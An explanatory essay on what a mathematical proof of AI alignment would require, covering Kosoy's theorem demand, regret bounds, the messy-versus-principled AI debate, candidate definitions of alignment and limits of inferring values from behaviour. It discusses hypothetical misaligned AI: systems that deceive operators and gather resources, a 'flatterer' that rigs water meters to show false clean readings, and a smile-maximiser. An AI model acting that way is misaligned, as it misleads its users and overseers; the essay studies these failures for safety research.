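# Proving that an AI is aligned: what a theorem or a well-defined conjecture would require, and whether one can be had

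## What it would mean to prove that an AI is aligned

A proof of alignment would show mathematically that a particular AI system tries to do what its user wants. In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argued that solving the alignment problem requires a mathematical theory that defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines an aligned AGI, and proves that some specific algorithm is an aligned AGI. Without a proof, she would settle for a well-defined conjecture supported by a great deal of evidence, like the conjecture in computer science that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some puzzles whose solutions a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly). She would accept less only in desperation, and would not call it a solution.

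She made the remark during a dispute over whether to align "messy" AI, found by a search process rather than designed, or to build "principled" AI from an explicit theory of reasoning. She thought this choice mattered less than what people could prove about the resulting algorithm. She wanted mathematics because an AI cleverer than people can bring about situations that they neither foresaw nor control. Nobody can vet such a system's plans one by one, so any assurance must cover actions that nobody has listed in advance, and she doubted that anything except mathematics could provide it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that careful informal analysis might be enough, for instance if a system were intelligent only to the extent that it imitated a person. Judging between them requires knowing what a proof would have to contain.

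### The terms of the demand

Informally, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, which is often called intent alignment. An aligned AI can still misjudge the world or its user, just as a secretary who books the wrong train because she misheard the time is still trying to do what her employer wants. A proof can use only terms with exact definitions, so "trying" and "wants" need formal substitutes. Someone has to supply these and persuade everyone else that they capture what people cared about, because a proof cannot establish that they do.

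*AGI* has the same problem, though less severely. The term usually means an AI that can learn and plan across most domains at or above the human level. Attempts to define it more exactly have mostly focused on how to measure it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term back to 1997 and concede that it is still unclear how to operationalise and measure general intelligence. They propose dividing cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and ranking a system on each by the share of a sample of adults it outperforms. This score would be a poor definition to use in a theorem because it depends on which people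 took the tests and which tasks the testers chose, though it may be a sensible way to compare systems.

Kosoy starts from the concept of an agent, which she described in an interview with Will Petillo as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it, and uses those models to make long-term plans. Her research aims to turn that description into a completely formal definition. In the simplest version, a utility function represents the goals by assigning a number to each outcome, and an agent is any system that chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs.

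Kosoy told Petillo that harmlessness by itself is trivial, since a program that does nothing is not dangerous. She wants aligned systems powerful enough to defend people against dangerous ones, so a proof has to establish competence and alignment together.

With present-day AI, the "specific algorithm" could mean either of two things. One is the *training procedure*, a short algorithm that engineers write, comprising a neural network's architecture, the data, and a rule for adjusting the network's numerical weights as it works through the data. The other is the *trained network* that the procedure produces, a fixed set of weights, which people then use. A theorem about the training procedure would cover every network that the procedure is likely to produce, but it would require an account of what networks learn from data, and nobody has a good one. As Kosoy told Petillo, researchers arrived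 at the details of deep learning mostly by trial and error, and the mathematical results cover only simple cases, such as networks of two or three layers. A theorem about one trained network could be proved without that account, because all the weights are available to inspect, but somebody would have to find a reason why the network behaves well in an enormous list of numbers.

Good behaviour in training is not such a reason. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes how a model can do well on its training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) yet act unsafely in a different setting, such as when it receives new kinds of input or an adversary picks the worst possible prompt.

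### Testing a sorting program and proving it correct

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, distinguishes measurement, which shows what somebody observed, from proof, which shows what must hold, and uses sorting as an example. Suppose a program takes a list of numbers and returns it in ascending order. One can test it on many lists, but twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 quintillion orders. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 77 years to test them all, and it would still not have tested any list of twenty-one numbers.

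A proof fits in a paragraph. Suppose the program sorts numbers the way many people arrange a hand of cards. It takes them one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. After the first number, the sorted part has only one entry, so it is in order. If the sorted part is in order after *k* numbers, it is in order after *k* + 1, because the program puts the new number after every entry that is no larger and before every entry that is larger. The sorted part is therefore in order at every stage, including the last, however long the list is. The proof covers even lists that no tester would think of, and Kosoy wants the same kind of guarantee for AI.

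The proof starts with the sorting program, a few lines of text that a person can read. It also needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do: the output must be in ascending order and must contain exactly the entries of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, much as the AI that does nothing passes for safe. Finally, the proof rests on *assumptions*, statements accepted without proof: that the program can compare any two entries, that the comparisons are consistent with one another, and that the machine executes the program faithfully. A chain of deductions from these assumptions shows that the program meets its specification, and this result is a *theorem*.

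The most obvious gap for alignment is the specification. Agarwal points out that there is no agreed mathematical function from a system to an alignment score, and no agreed set of necessary and sufficient conditions for being aligned. Developers optimise substitutes, such as human preference ratings and benchmark results. Calling a system "99% aligned" is meaningless, because there is no agreed measure of alignment. The lack of a specification hurts testing as much as proof. An engineer who certifies an aircraft control system without a full proof still has a target, a way to compute the distance from it, and a tolerance justified by the consequences of failure.

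Agarwal goes further and asserts, but does not prove, that the gap is structural because human values and intent resist complete formalisation. The main results of the paper, a preprint by an independent researcher, are proved on the assumption that somebody has filled the gap, and Kosoy's whole programme depends on somebody being able to fill it. A specification may not need to spell out human values in full, however. The specification for sorting refers to the input list without stating what is on it, and a specification for alignment might refer to the user's wishes in the same way, whatever they turn out to be. It would still need an exact account of what it is for a person to have a wish, and there is no agreed account.

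The assumptions are also a problem. Sorting happens inside the computer, but an AI with any real influence acts on a world of people, firms and other AIs, and whether its actions turn out well depends on how these others behave. A proof must assume something about their behavior, and if that assumption is false, even a correct theorem does not apply to the actual world. A trained network is as definite as a sorting program, but it is not a close counterpart, because nobody wrote it with an argument for its correctness in mind.

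### Regret

One part of AI theory does have an exact and widely used measure of success. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The usual measure of how well such a learner does is its *regret*, the reward that it loses by comparison with the best policy for the environment it is in, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Over a horizon of *T* steps,

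Regret(*T*) = B(*T*) − L(*T*),

where B(*T*) is the largest expected total reward that any policy could collect in that environment, and L(*T*) is the expected total that the learner collects. The comparison is a severe one, because the best policy may embody knowledge of the environment that the learner starts without.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which a learner has two actions. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 each time, but once the learner takes action *b*, every later reward is 0 whatever it does. Over 100 steps, the best policy collects 100. Suppose a learner that knows nothing chooses its first action by tossing a coin, and keeps taking *a* if that gives a reward. It is equally likely to collect 100 or 0, so its expected total is 50 and its regret is 50. Over 1,000 steps, its regret is 500.

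If the effect of *b* is not permanent, choosing *b* loses the learner only one step's reward. The same learner tosses its coin once, sees which action gives the reward, and takes that action from then on. Its regret is half a point, whether over 100 steps or 1,000. Researchers call regret *sublinear* when the regret per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, as it does here, and they treat sublinear regret as the formal way of saying that the learner has learned its environment.

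If *b* is irreversible, the loss per step does not shrink. Kosoy calls the state that *b* leads to a *trap*, and even a clever learner cannot guarantee that it will avoid one. Suppose there is a second environment in which *a* and *b* are swapped, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in. If it takes *a* first with probability *p*, it loses at least (1 − *p*)*T* in the first environment and at least *pT* in the second. These bounds add up to *T*, so in at least one environment it loses at least half of what it could have gained. Any proof that regret is small must therefore assume something, such as that the environment contains no traps or that the learner has somebody to ask.

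### The general form of an alignment theorem

With these pieces one can write down the kind of statement that Kosoy's demand calls for:

*Under assumptions H, algorithm A satisfies property P with probability at least 1 − d.*

Here *d* is the small probability of failure that the theorem allows. The randomness may come from the training data, random choices inside the algorithm, or the environment. For the sorting program, *d* is zero. An *alignment theorem* is a proved statement of this form in which P is a formal definition of "aligned". An *alignment conjecture* is an unproved statement of the same form. It must be precise enough for a critic to know what would refute it, namely a case that meets every condition in H and in which A fails to have P more often than *d* allows. "Models that learn from human writing will turn out well disposed" is not such a conjecture, because nobody has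 specified what would refute it. The sections below examine the difficulties that A, P, H and the proof each raise.

Theorems of this form already exist for learning agents. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Under standard assumptions from online learning theory, the paper gives an algorithm whose regret and number of questions to the mentor both grow sublinearly with the horizon, even when some mistakes are irreversible. This means that the learner's average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the horizon grows.

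In Kosoy's 2019 result, an earlier case, H contains two main conditions. The first is that the true environment is one of a finite list of candidates, each with finitely many states and actions. The second is that the learner has an advisor who never steps into a trap and who takes the best long-term action with at least some small fixed probability. A is an algorithm that picks a candidate at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that candidate for a while, and hands the decision to the advisor whenever it is not confident that an action is safe.

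P has two parts. For the first, Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ just below 1, scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, and proves an upper limit on regret proportional to the fourth root of 1 − γ. If the learner looks sixteen times as far ahead, the limit on the share of reward it can lose halves, whereas the coin-tossing learner loses about half the reward however far ahead it looks. The second part limits the probability that the learner turns to the advisor more than *K* times, and this probability plays the role of *d*. If the learner looks sixteen times as far ahead, doubling *K* is enough to keep *d* from rising.

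The theorem leaves most of the 2017 demand unmet. The algorithm keeps an explicit list of every candidate environment, and the bound on regret grows somewhat faster than the length of the list, which rules out any list long enough to include the real world. The theorem also assumes an advisor that cannot make a fatal mistake. Finally, Kosoy fixes one reward function in advance for every candidate, so somebody must write down what the user wants before the theorem applies.

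## Whether "messy" and "principled" AI is a real distinction

Kosoy designed the learner in her 2019 theorem step by step. Nobody designs a trained network that way, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. In 2017 Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, wrote about the disagreement, and Kosoy made her demand for a theorem in the discussion that followed. Taylor compared Christiano's view with that of three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose views she thought similar enough to treat as one. The MIRI researchers wanted principled AI, based on theories like Bayesian probability, which gives rules for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. Christiano wanted to align messy AI, such as networks trained by gradient descent.

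Taylor thought the two sides agreed about the danger but differed over what to do about it. Both accepted that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, that it would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators whatever its goal, and that patching one failure at a time would not help.

### Understanding reasoning or converting capabilities

The MIRI researchers wanted to become less confused about reasoning. Taylor's example of what they hoped for is minimax, the classic method for playing games such as chess. The program checks each move, the opponent's best reply, its own best answer to that reply, and so on, and picks the move that leaves it best off against perfect play. People do not play chess this way, but they can imagine doing so, and they can understand an explanation of why the program moved its rook. Researchers could explain an AI's actions in the same way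 if they had a similar idealised algorithm for intelligence in general. Without one, they would need another reason to think the AI was aligned, and the MIRI researchers found it hard to imagine what that would be.

They did not expect mainstream research to supply the understanding, because neural networks let engineers do without it. For example, an engineer can train a network to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that there is no time to prove or refute. The network may guess well, but training it doesn't teach anyone what makes a guess reasonable.

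Christiano reasoned that safety researchers are a small minority in AI and are unlikely to invent better AI than everyone else, so they should look for ways to turn whatever capabilities exist into equally powerful aligned systems. Suppose an unaligned system is competent because gradient descent found weights that score well on some proxy for competence. Then either people can build an aligned system that works for the same reason, with weights that score well on a proxy for both competence and alignment, or there is a *fundamental obstruction*, a good reason why a whole class of attempts must fail. In Christiano's experience, almost every technical problem either can be solved or has such an obstruction. Finding an obstruction would also be useful, because it would show which requirement to relax and help convince developers that they had to coordinate.

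In the discussion he stated the goal more precisely. For a given research programme, he wanted a recipe for turning its hardware, model types and optimisation methods into a benign AI as capable as the programme's own. The extra cost should grow more slowly than the programme's cost. He expected such recipes to exist for some programmes but not others. He thought he might fail, for example, with a system that learns to predict how people rate translations and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating.

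Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that anyone would find a useful obstruction. He argued that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so the likelier problem is that they take more resources to build, for many messy reasons. He added that if someone proved that one design is hard to align, developers would assume that another would work. Christiano replied that showing a particular research programme to be dangerous would be enough, because people could then avoid it or take precautions.

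Kosoy, who cared about what people could prove, called the choice a false dichotomy and doubted that "messy" and "principled" marked a meaningful difference. Taylor conceded that the original question looked like a false dichotomy and that it was no longer obvious where the disagreement lay. She guessed that it was about whether researchers would succeed by developing aligned versions of generic algorithms, such as deep learning with further algorithms on top, or by making their own. Either way, she thought, they would end up with an argument for why the result was aligned. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from AI Impacts, also described many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI as messy and still imprecise.

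### A clear procedure with an unclear product

The most literal version of the distinction is between messy AI produced by search and principled AI produced by design. Real systems combine search and design, since engineers design the training procedure, which then searches for the weights. The MIRI researchers would have allowed messy components inside a principled system, as long as those components had tightly restricted capabilities.

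Origin is also a poor guide to what people can prove. Gradient descent is a search, but its rule fits on one line:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the error with respect to each weight),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a model scores plans using two weights. It adds *w*₁ if the plan does what the user wants, and *w*₂ if the plan looks good to the user. In the training data every plan has both features or neither, and the correct scores are 1 and 0. The model therefore makes no mistakes in training whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. If the measure of error is the squared difference from the correct score, the slope is the same for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount. Their sum moves towards 1 and their difference never changes. With η = 0.1, each step on a plan that has both features removes two-fifths of the remaining gap.

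This proves that the procedure learns its training data from any starting point, but not which model it produces. Starting from weights of 0 and 0, training ends at ½ and ½. Starting from 0 and 2, it ends at −½ and 1½, and that model prefers a plan that merely looks good to one that does what the user wants. Both models fit the training data perfectly. If engineers draw the two starting weights independently from the same bell curve, there is exactly a one-half chance that the finished model gives more weight to what the user wants than to what looks good. A theorem that this procedure produces models with the right preference would therefore have to allow a failure probability *d* of one half.

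Taylor gave the general form of this problem as an example of a fundamental obstruction. When new inputs are clearly different from the training inputs, the training data cannot show whether a model will generalise. A proof then needs more assumptions or different data. Here, adding some plans to the training data that look good but are not what the user wants would be enough, because they would force *w*₂ to 0 and *w*₁ to 1.

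In this example, a theorem about one finished model is much easier to prove, since anyone can read the two weights and see which is larger. In a large network, nobody knows which weights, if any, represent what the user wants. Calling both the procedure and the model it produces "messy" obscures the choice between proving a theorem about one or the other.

Conversely, a designed system may come with no guarantee of good behaviour. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method of prediction that would need unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and predicts by weighted vote. Few methods are more principled, but Taylor thought it unsafe, drawing on an argument by Christiano. Some short programs simulate a physical universe in which civilisations may arise. One such civilisation might work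 out that somebody is using the program's output to make predictions, and arrange for the predictions to be accurate until a false one served its purposes. The argument is speculative and informal, but the method's elegance is not a reason to reject it. Kosoy described a simpler failure. If a Bayesian agent starts out thinking it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it will never lift the arm, and so will never learn otherwise.

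Kosoy's proposal to sort systems by what people can prove about them is more useful, but it still does not divide algorithms into two kinds. In the example with two weights, one statement about gradient descent has a short proof, while another statement about the same algorithm is false half the time. What people can prove also changes as mathematics advances. Researchers deciding what to work on have to guess which proofs they can find, and which ones they can find depends partly on what intelligence is like.

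### Whether intelligence has a simple core

In her 2018 research agenda, Kosoy was confident that a mathematical theory of intelligence is possible. She was less sure whether people could design a strong AI from simple mathematical principles, or whether any strong AI must be an enormous collection of heuristics found by trial and error. She leaned towards simple principles because humans evolved to survive in one sort of environment but have used their intelligence to solve problems in very different ones.

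Christiano did not see why this pointed towards simplicity, since the human brain itself looks like a product of trial and error. Kosoy replied that a brain produced in this way could still contain a simple mathematical core, badly implemented and surrounded by legacy code. She contrasted two views:

- **View A:** a simple algorithm corresponds to what people call intelligence, and can solve any problem in some very broad domain.
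- **View B:** intelligence is a large number of unrelated algorithms, each tailored to particular problems, and only fairly crude trial and error produces them.

If View A is right, trial and error on the problems of prehistoric life has a fair chance of finding the general algorithm, because a search finds simple things more often than complicated ones. Under View B, it should yield something that solves those problems and almost nothing else, so it would be very surprising that people landed on the moon.

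Christiano held a third view, that intelligence is most plausibly a large number of innovations, each of which makes a mind slightly more effective across a reasonably broad range of tasks. He suggested that the human body is similar, with no simple core but many features that help with many kinds of physical work. This alternative makes the moon landing much weaker evidence for View A. If the innovations are broadly useful, people who evolved on the savannah should be able to do a good deal elsewhere, so the landing is strong evidence against View B but hardly any against Christiano's view.

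Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core, roughly a spine with jointed limbs and fingers, and that the rest makes it more efficient. She thought the same might hold for minds if one measures performance coarsely, for instance by ignoring any slowdown that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and that only a few of Christiano's innovations would then matter. A coarse measure makes theorems easier to prove, but it can also count a system as a success when it is too slow to be useful.

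In September 2018 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, named the wider outlook "realism about rationality". Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is essential to biology, but no simple equation derives an organism's fitness from more basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Realists, in Ngo's sense, expect intelligence to be more like momentum. Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, partly because human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. He granted that the range of human abilities supports the realists, but pointed out that animals can also thrive in new environments even though their fitness is hard to formalise.

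Kosoy objected to the example because fitness is the expected number of an organism's descendants, and biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. The complexity is in the particular organism. A general theory of planets could explain which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely without giving a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Similarly, a theory of intelligence would describe possible minds in general and leave out the quirks of any one of them.

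A commenter replied that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps by a simple method, about *n*^2.8 by a more complicated one, and about *n*^2.4 by one that is more complicated still. Kosoy thought her case still held. She expected mathematicians to be able to prove whether there is a best method they can understand or the methods grow more complicated without limit as they approach the best possible speed. The theory of a problem can be simple even if its best solution is not. A simple theory helps with defining intelligence, but a proof that a particular complicated solution is safe still has to deal with its complications.

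Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, denied that MIRI's research depended on realism about rationality. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but that biologists were still much better off for having the theory of evolution. One critic accepted the comparison but argued that an imprecise theory supports conclusions only about things close to it, such as that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. People can stack many layers only when each is almost exact, as when programmers build a search engine on logic gates without thinking about the gates. A theory of rationality would have to reach safe AGI by way of machine learning, which the critic thought was too many layers. Demski replied that an argument for security can rest on a few assumptions, each very likely, without an accurate model of everything else. The critic answered that those assumptions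 have to be about the system people actually build, and that it is hard to be confident of them if the underlying theory is imprecise. The assumptions of an alignment theorem would face the same difficulty.

By 2020 Ngo preferred to describe the disagreement as being about how much people can learn about the AGIs that worry them from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. The participants have never agreed on what they are arguing about, and the title of a wiki entry on the debate, *Something like realism about rationality*, reflects this.

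### After the success of deep learning

Deep learning since 2017 has confirmed Christiano's practical premise. The most capable AI systems come from training procedures that nobody derived from a theory of reasoning, so a theory of alignment that could not be applied to them would not cover the systems people use.

That does not settle whether intelligence has a simple core, because under View A a search would find the general algorithm if there is one. Trained networks can do a wide range of things, which is further evidence against View B but fits both View A and Christiano's alternative. To settle it, researchers would have to find out what the networks have learned, and there is only a little evidence that it resembles an ideal from theory. Cole Wyeth, a mathematically minded researcher, predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting the kind of data that Solomonoff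 induction assumes, without extra training. He reported that they apparently are, but called the connection very loose.

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) is an essay about the field of that name, the theoretical study of what agents are. Altair says he works almost entirely by mathematics and philosophy, and finds it hard to think how experiments would be relevant. One reader objected that the field's main ideas predate deep learning and supposedly apply to any architecture, so researchers have little way of knowing whether they fit the AI that people are building. The reader wanted the ideas tested on humans and on current AI models, which are cheap to experiment on. Altair replied that after more than three years he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check, though he intends it to eventually make testable predictions about current systems. Ngo wrote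 in the same discussion that he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to realism about rationality.

Only the distinction in Taylor's guess holds up, and it still affects which research to do. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* endorses the mission of Dovetail, a group that studies the nature of AI agents through foundational mathematics, over merely "following empirical gradients" towards capable systems. Researchers of this kind can choose the algorithm A in the general form of an alignment theorem so that its structure makes a proof easier. They need only one success, though the algorithm has to be capable enough to matter. Researchers who follow Christiano's original plan take A from whoever is building the most capable AI, and have to find an aligned counterpart for every method that might turn out to be the most capable.

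Taylor thought this difference was the most likely reason Christiano's approach might fail, because finding a single good AI may be far easier than converting arbitrary ones. Even so, she was more hopeful about his approach than about the alternatives, because she expected any failure to reveal a clear obstruction. She also saw a way to combine the two. Theorists might find an algorithm that reasons well but is far too slow to run, and Christiano's methods might then train a network to approximate it. To extend a theorem about the slow algorithm to the network, someone would also have to prove that the network approximates the algorithm closely enough, including on inputs unlike any in its training.

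## Defining the system, the user's values and success

A proof that an AI is aligned is only as good as its definition of "aligned". Mathematicians can catch a faulty proof by checking its steps, but if the definition is wrong, every step can be valid and the system can still be dangerous.

*AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion, includes an example in which engineers train a network to recognise smiling faces and attach it to an extremely capable planner, which tries to make the network detect as many smiles as possible. In the laboratory, the best the planner can do is make the scientists smile at its camera, so it seems to work. Once it can act on the wider world, it covers the universe with cameras pointed at smiley faces. A proof that the planner maximises detected smiles would be correct, but it would not show that the planner is aligned.

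### Four candidate definitions and three systems

Suppose a town has lead in its water, and the head of the waterworks asks an AI to remove it. On her scale of values, clean water is worth 100, leaving things as they are 0, and permanently poisoning the aquifer −1,000. Suppose also that some policy would clean the water at no risk. Three systems are available. The first does nothing. The second leaves the lead in the water and adjusts the meters so that she sees clean readings and is delighted. The third cleans the water but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning the aquifer.

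One candidate definition of "aligned" is *low regret on the user's utility function*. The useful system's expected score is 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9, so its regret is 1.1, while the other two systems each have a regret of 100. This ranking looks right, but it depends on the value she assigns to a poisoned aquifer, which she would find hard to supply. If that value were −100,000 instead of −1,000, the useful system's expected score would be −0.1, slightly worse than doing nothing.

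Another candidate definition is a *probability of catastrophe below some threshold*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to estimate this probability from a network's weights and train the network to lower it. To use this definition, someone has to specify which outcomes are catastrophic, but doesn't have to write a full utility function. They also have to specify what counts as the system and what period the probability covers. If a thousand towns each use a copy of the useful system, and each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of poisoning its town's aquifer, the chance that at least one aquifer is poisoned is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

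In the 2017 discussion, Christiano proposed that an AI should be *benign*, meaning that it is not actively optimising for anything bad. As with intent alignment, an AI that does harm through incompetence can still be benign. He did not formally define "optimising for" or "bad", and said he did not yet know whether "benign" would make sense as an abstraction. Wei Dai objected that an AI that led its user to false philosophical conclusions could hardly be benign, and that nobody knew how to show that an AI would not do this. Christiano thought it was enough for the AI to try to follow the user's own preferences about how to deliberate.

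The last candidate is *deference to the user's later judgement*, which means the AI should act so that the user will later approve. The researcher at ARC finds a local version the most plausible. In this version, the AI would keep the user safe and help her learn about the world according to her present preferences, and would leave the hard questions to her future self.

With a tolerance chosen for each definition, the three systems score as follows.

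| Definition | Idle system | Flatterer | Useful but risky system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of at most 5 on the user's utility function | Fails (100) | Fails (100) | Passes (1.1) |
| Chance of catastrophe of at most 1 in 10,000 | Passes (0) | Passes (0) | Fails (1 in 1,000) |
| Benign | Passes | Undecided | Passes, if any harm is an accident |
| User's later rating averages at least 95 | Fails (0) | Passes (100) | Passes (98.9) |

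The idle system passes two of the four, which supports Kosoy's point that harmlessness by itself is trivial. Changing the goal to something harmless does not help, because if an AI's utility function is zero for every outcome, every policy has zero regret, including idleness and poisoning the aquifer.

The flatterer is a worse problem for the last definition, because it scores higher than the system that cleans the water, and anyone who selected systems by the user's later rating would choose it. The researcher at ARC calls distinguishing "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good" a real technical problem, and wants the AI's actions to have no influence on the judgement used to score them. It is hard to say exactly what this rules out, because an AI that teaches the user chemistry also changes her later judgement, and she would probably want it to. The same researcher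 thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align an AI to.

A definition that requires both low regret and a low chance of catastrophe rejects all three systems. This is reasonable when a safe way to clean the water exists, but the definition still needs the user's utility function.

### Values that concern things nobody observes

The classic justification for treating a person's wants as a utility function is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about preferences between gambles. Li (2025) checked the theorem with a computer proof assistant in *From Axioms to Algorithms*. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, her preferences never run in a circle, they do not jump suddenly as the odds change, and mixing two gambles with the same third one never changes which she prefers. Then some utility function represents her preferences, meaning that she always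 prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Experiments suggest that real people sometimes violate the last condition.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy answers the objection that people have no utility functions. Kosoy argues that calling an AI "aligned" or "good" already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values, so a theory of alignment may assume it too. Physicists likewise talk usefully about the Sun's centre of mass, although nothing settles exactly which particles belong to the Sun. The argument is a good reason to start with this assumption, but it does not show how much error the assumption introduces.

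A further difficulty, which Kosoy calls *value ontology*, concerns what the utility function is about. In standard reinforcement learning theory, rewards depend on what the learner observes. This is also true of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which combines Solomonoff induction with expected utility maximisation. But people care about things they never observe, such as how many strangers have malaria. Similarly, the head of the waterworks cares about the lead in the water but sees only the meter readings.

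The obvious repair is to give each observation the average utility of the situations that could lie behind it, but a guarantee about this translated utility function is not a guarantee about the original. Suppose the AI believes that 90% of clean readings are accurate. A clean reading is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If the meter in this town happens to be broken and always shows clean water, the AI gets the full 90 by doing nothing. It has zero regret on the translated function but a regret of 100 on the user's, because the translation averages over possible worlds and the town is in only one of them. Kosoy adds that two agents with different observations have no common scale after such a translation, so one cannot even state that their preferences are aligned.

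She proposes instead to let rewards depend on hidden states of the world. This makes learning harder because the agent may never observe the evidence it needs, so ruling out traps is no longer enough to guarantee that it can learn to do well.

### Why behaviour does not show what a person wants

Even if the theory includes hidden values, somebody has to work out what they are. One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward function, however much of it the learner sees.

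They suppose that the learner already knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what she would do in every situation. They then try to split the policy into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. A pair explains her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Three pairs always do, and none is any use:

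- She wants nothing. *R* is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π whatever the reward function.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does. *R* is 1 for the action that π takes in each situation and 0 for every other action, and her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants never to do what she does. *R* is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for the others, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

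Each sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behavior. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Suppose the head of the waterworks orders filters because she wants clean water and plans fairly well. The opposite explanation, that she wants dirty water but plans as though she wanted clean water, predicts the same orders.

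It is natural to prefer the simplest explanation, but this does not help. Let *K* be the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Anyone who has a pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and anyone who has the policy can build the three useless pairs with a few extra lines of code. For every pair (*p*, *R*) that explains π, therefore,

*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁ and *K*(useless pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*₂,

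where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants. No explanation can beat the useless ones by more than *c*₁ + *c*₂, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible one is more complex, since it must describe the person's biases separately from her wants. The twin with the opposite reward function is about as simple as the original. The argument is only partly formal, because the constants depend on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language that describes the right answer with a single symbol, and there is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable.

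A theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function that fits all the observations gives it at least half the largest possible regret. More observation cannot help, because the learner already knows the person's whole policy. It needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they plan, which it could not deduce from behaviour. People evidently have some, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

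The result matters for AI systems as well as people. A definition such as "benign" refers to what a system is trying to do, which even a complete record of its behaviour would not settle.

Kosoy argues that behaviour is a better guide to a person's values than this. She proposes measuring how far a system is an agent by finding the utility function that best explains its behaviour. A function scores higher the better the behaviour maximises it, and lower the longer its description. Suppose a person's policy takes a thousand bits to describe. A utility function that merely rewards following the policy gains about a thousand bits for fit and loses about a thousand for length, so it scores about zero as an explanation. The backwards explanation, that someone who keeps cleaning the water wants it dirty, also scores badly, because cleaning the water is a poor way to make it dirty.

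This reply handles the examples by assuming that people are generally good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would count that as a normative assumption, so the proposal fits their conclusion better than it refutes it. The assumption is mild, and the harder question is whether it picks out a single utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI would follow exactly the same policy for two different utility functions, the two functions must agree in a certain local sense. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Even a correct version would apply only to perfect agents, which don't need a better planner.

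Any method of this kind will also make assumptions that are slightly wrong. For example, a learner might assume that people discount the future at a constant rate when they actually give extra weight to the present. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* therefore asks whether a small error in the assumptions causes only a small error in the inferred reward function.

The answer depends on what "small" means. Multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves every preference as it was, even though the numbers change enormously. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference. A useful measure of the distance between two reward functions therefore has to compare the behaviour they favour. The overview's author believes that, with a little more attention from other researchers, a mathematical theory of how to specify goals is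 realistic within one to three years. Such a theory would not establish whether a trained network actually adopts the specified goal.

### Building the user into the theory

Kosoy's 2019 theorem took the reward function as given. *Physicalist Superimitation*, the proposal she describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, would define the user and the user's values within the theory itself. Superimitation means pursuing the same goals as somebody else, but much more effectively. In outline, the AI would choose its policy as follows:

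1. For each hypothesis about the universe, work out which computations the universe is running, and use the measure of agency to find the agents among them.
2. Identify the user as the agent who is in a short, tight causal loop with the AI when it starts. For example, the AI might wake up in a room where the user reads everything it prints and it watches the user through a camera. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no such agent or more than one.
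3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, using in each one the utility function of the user it contains.

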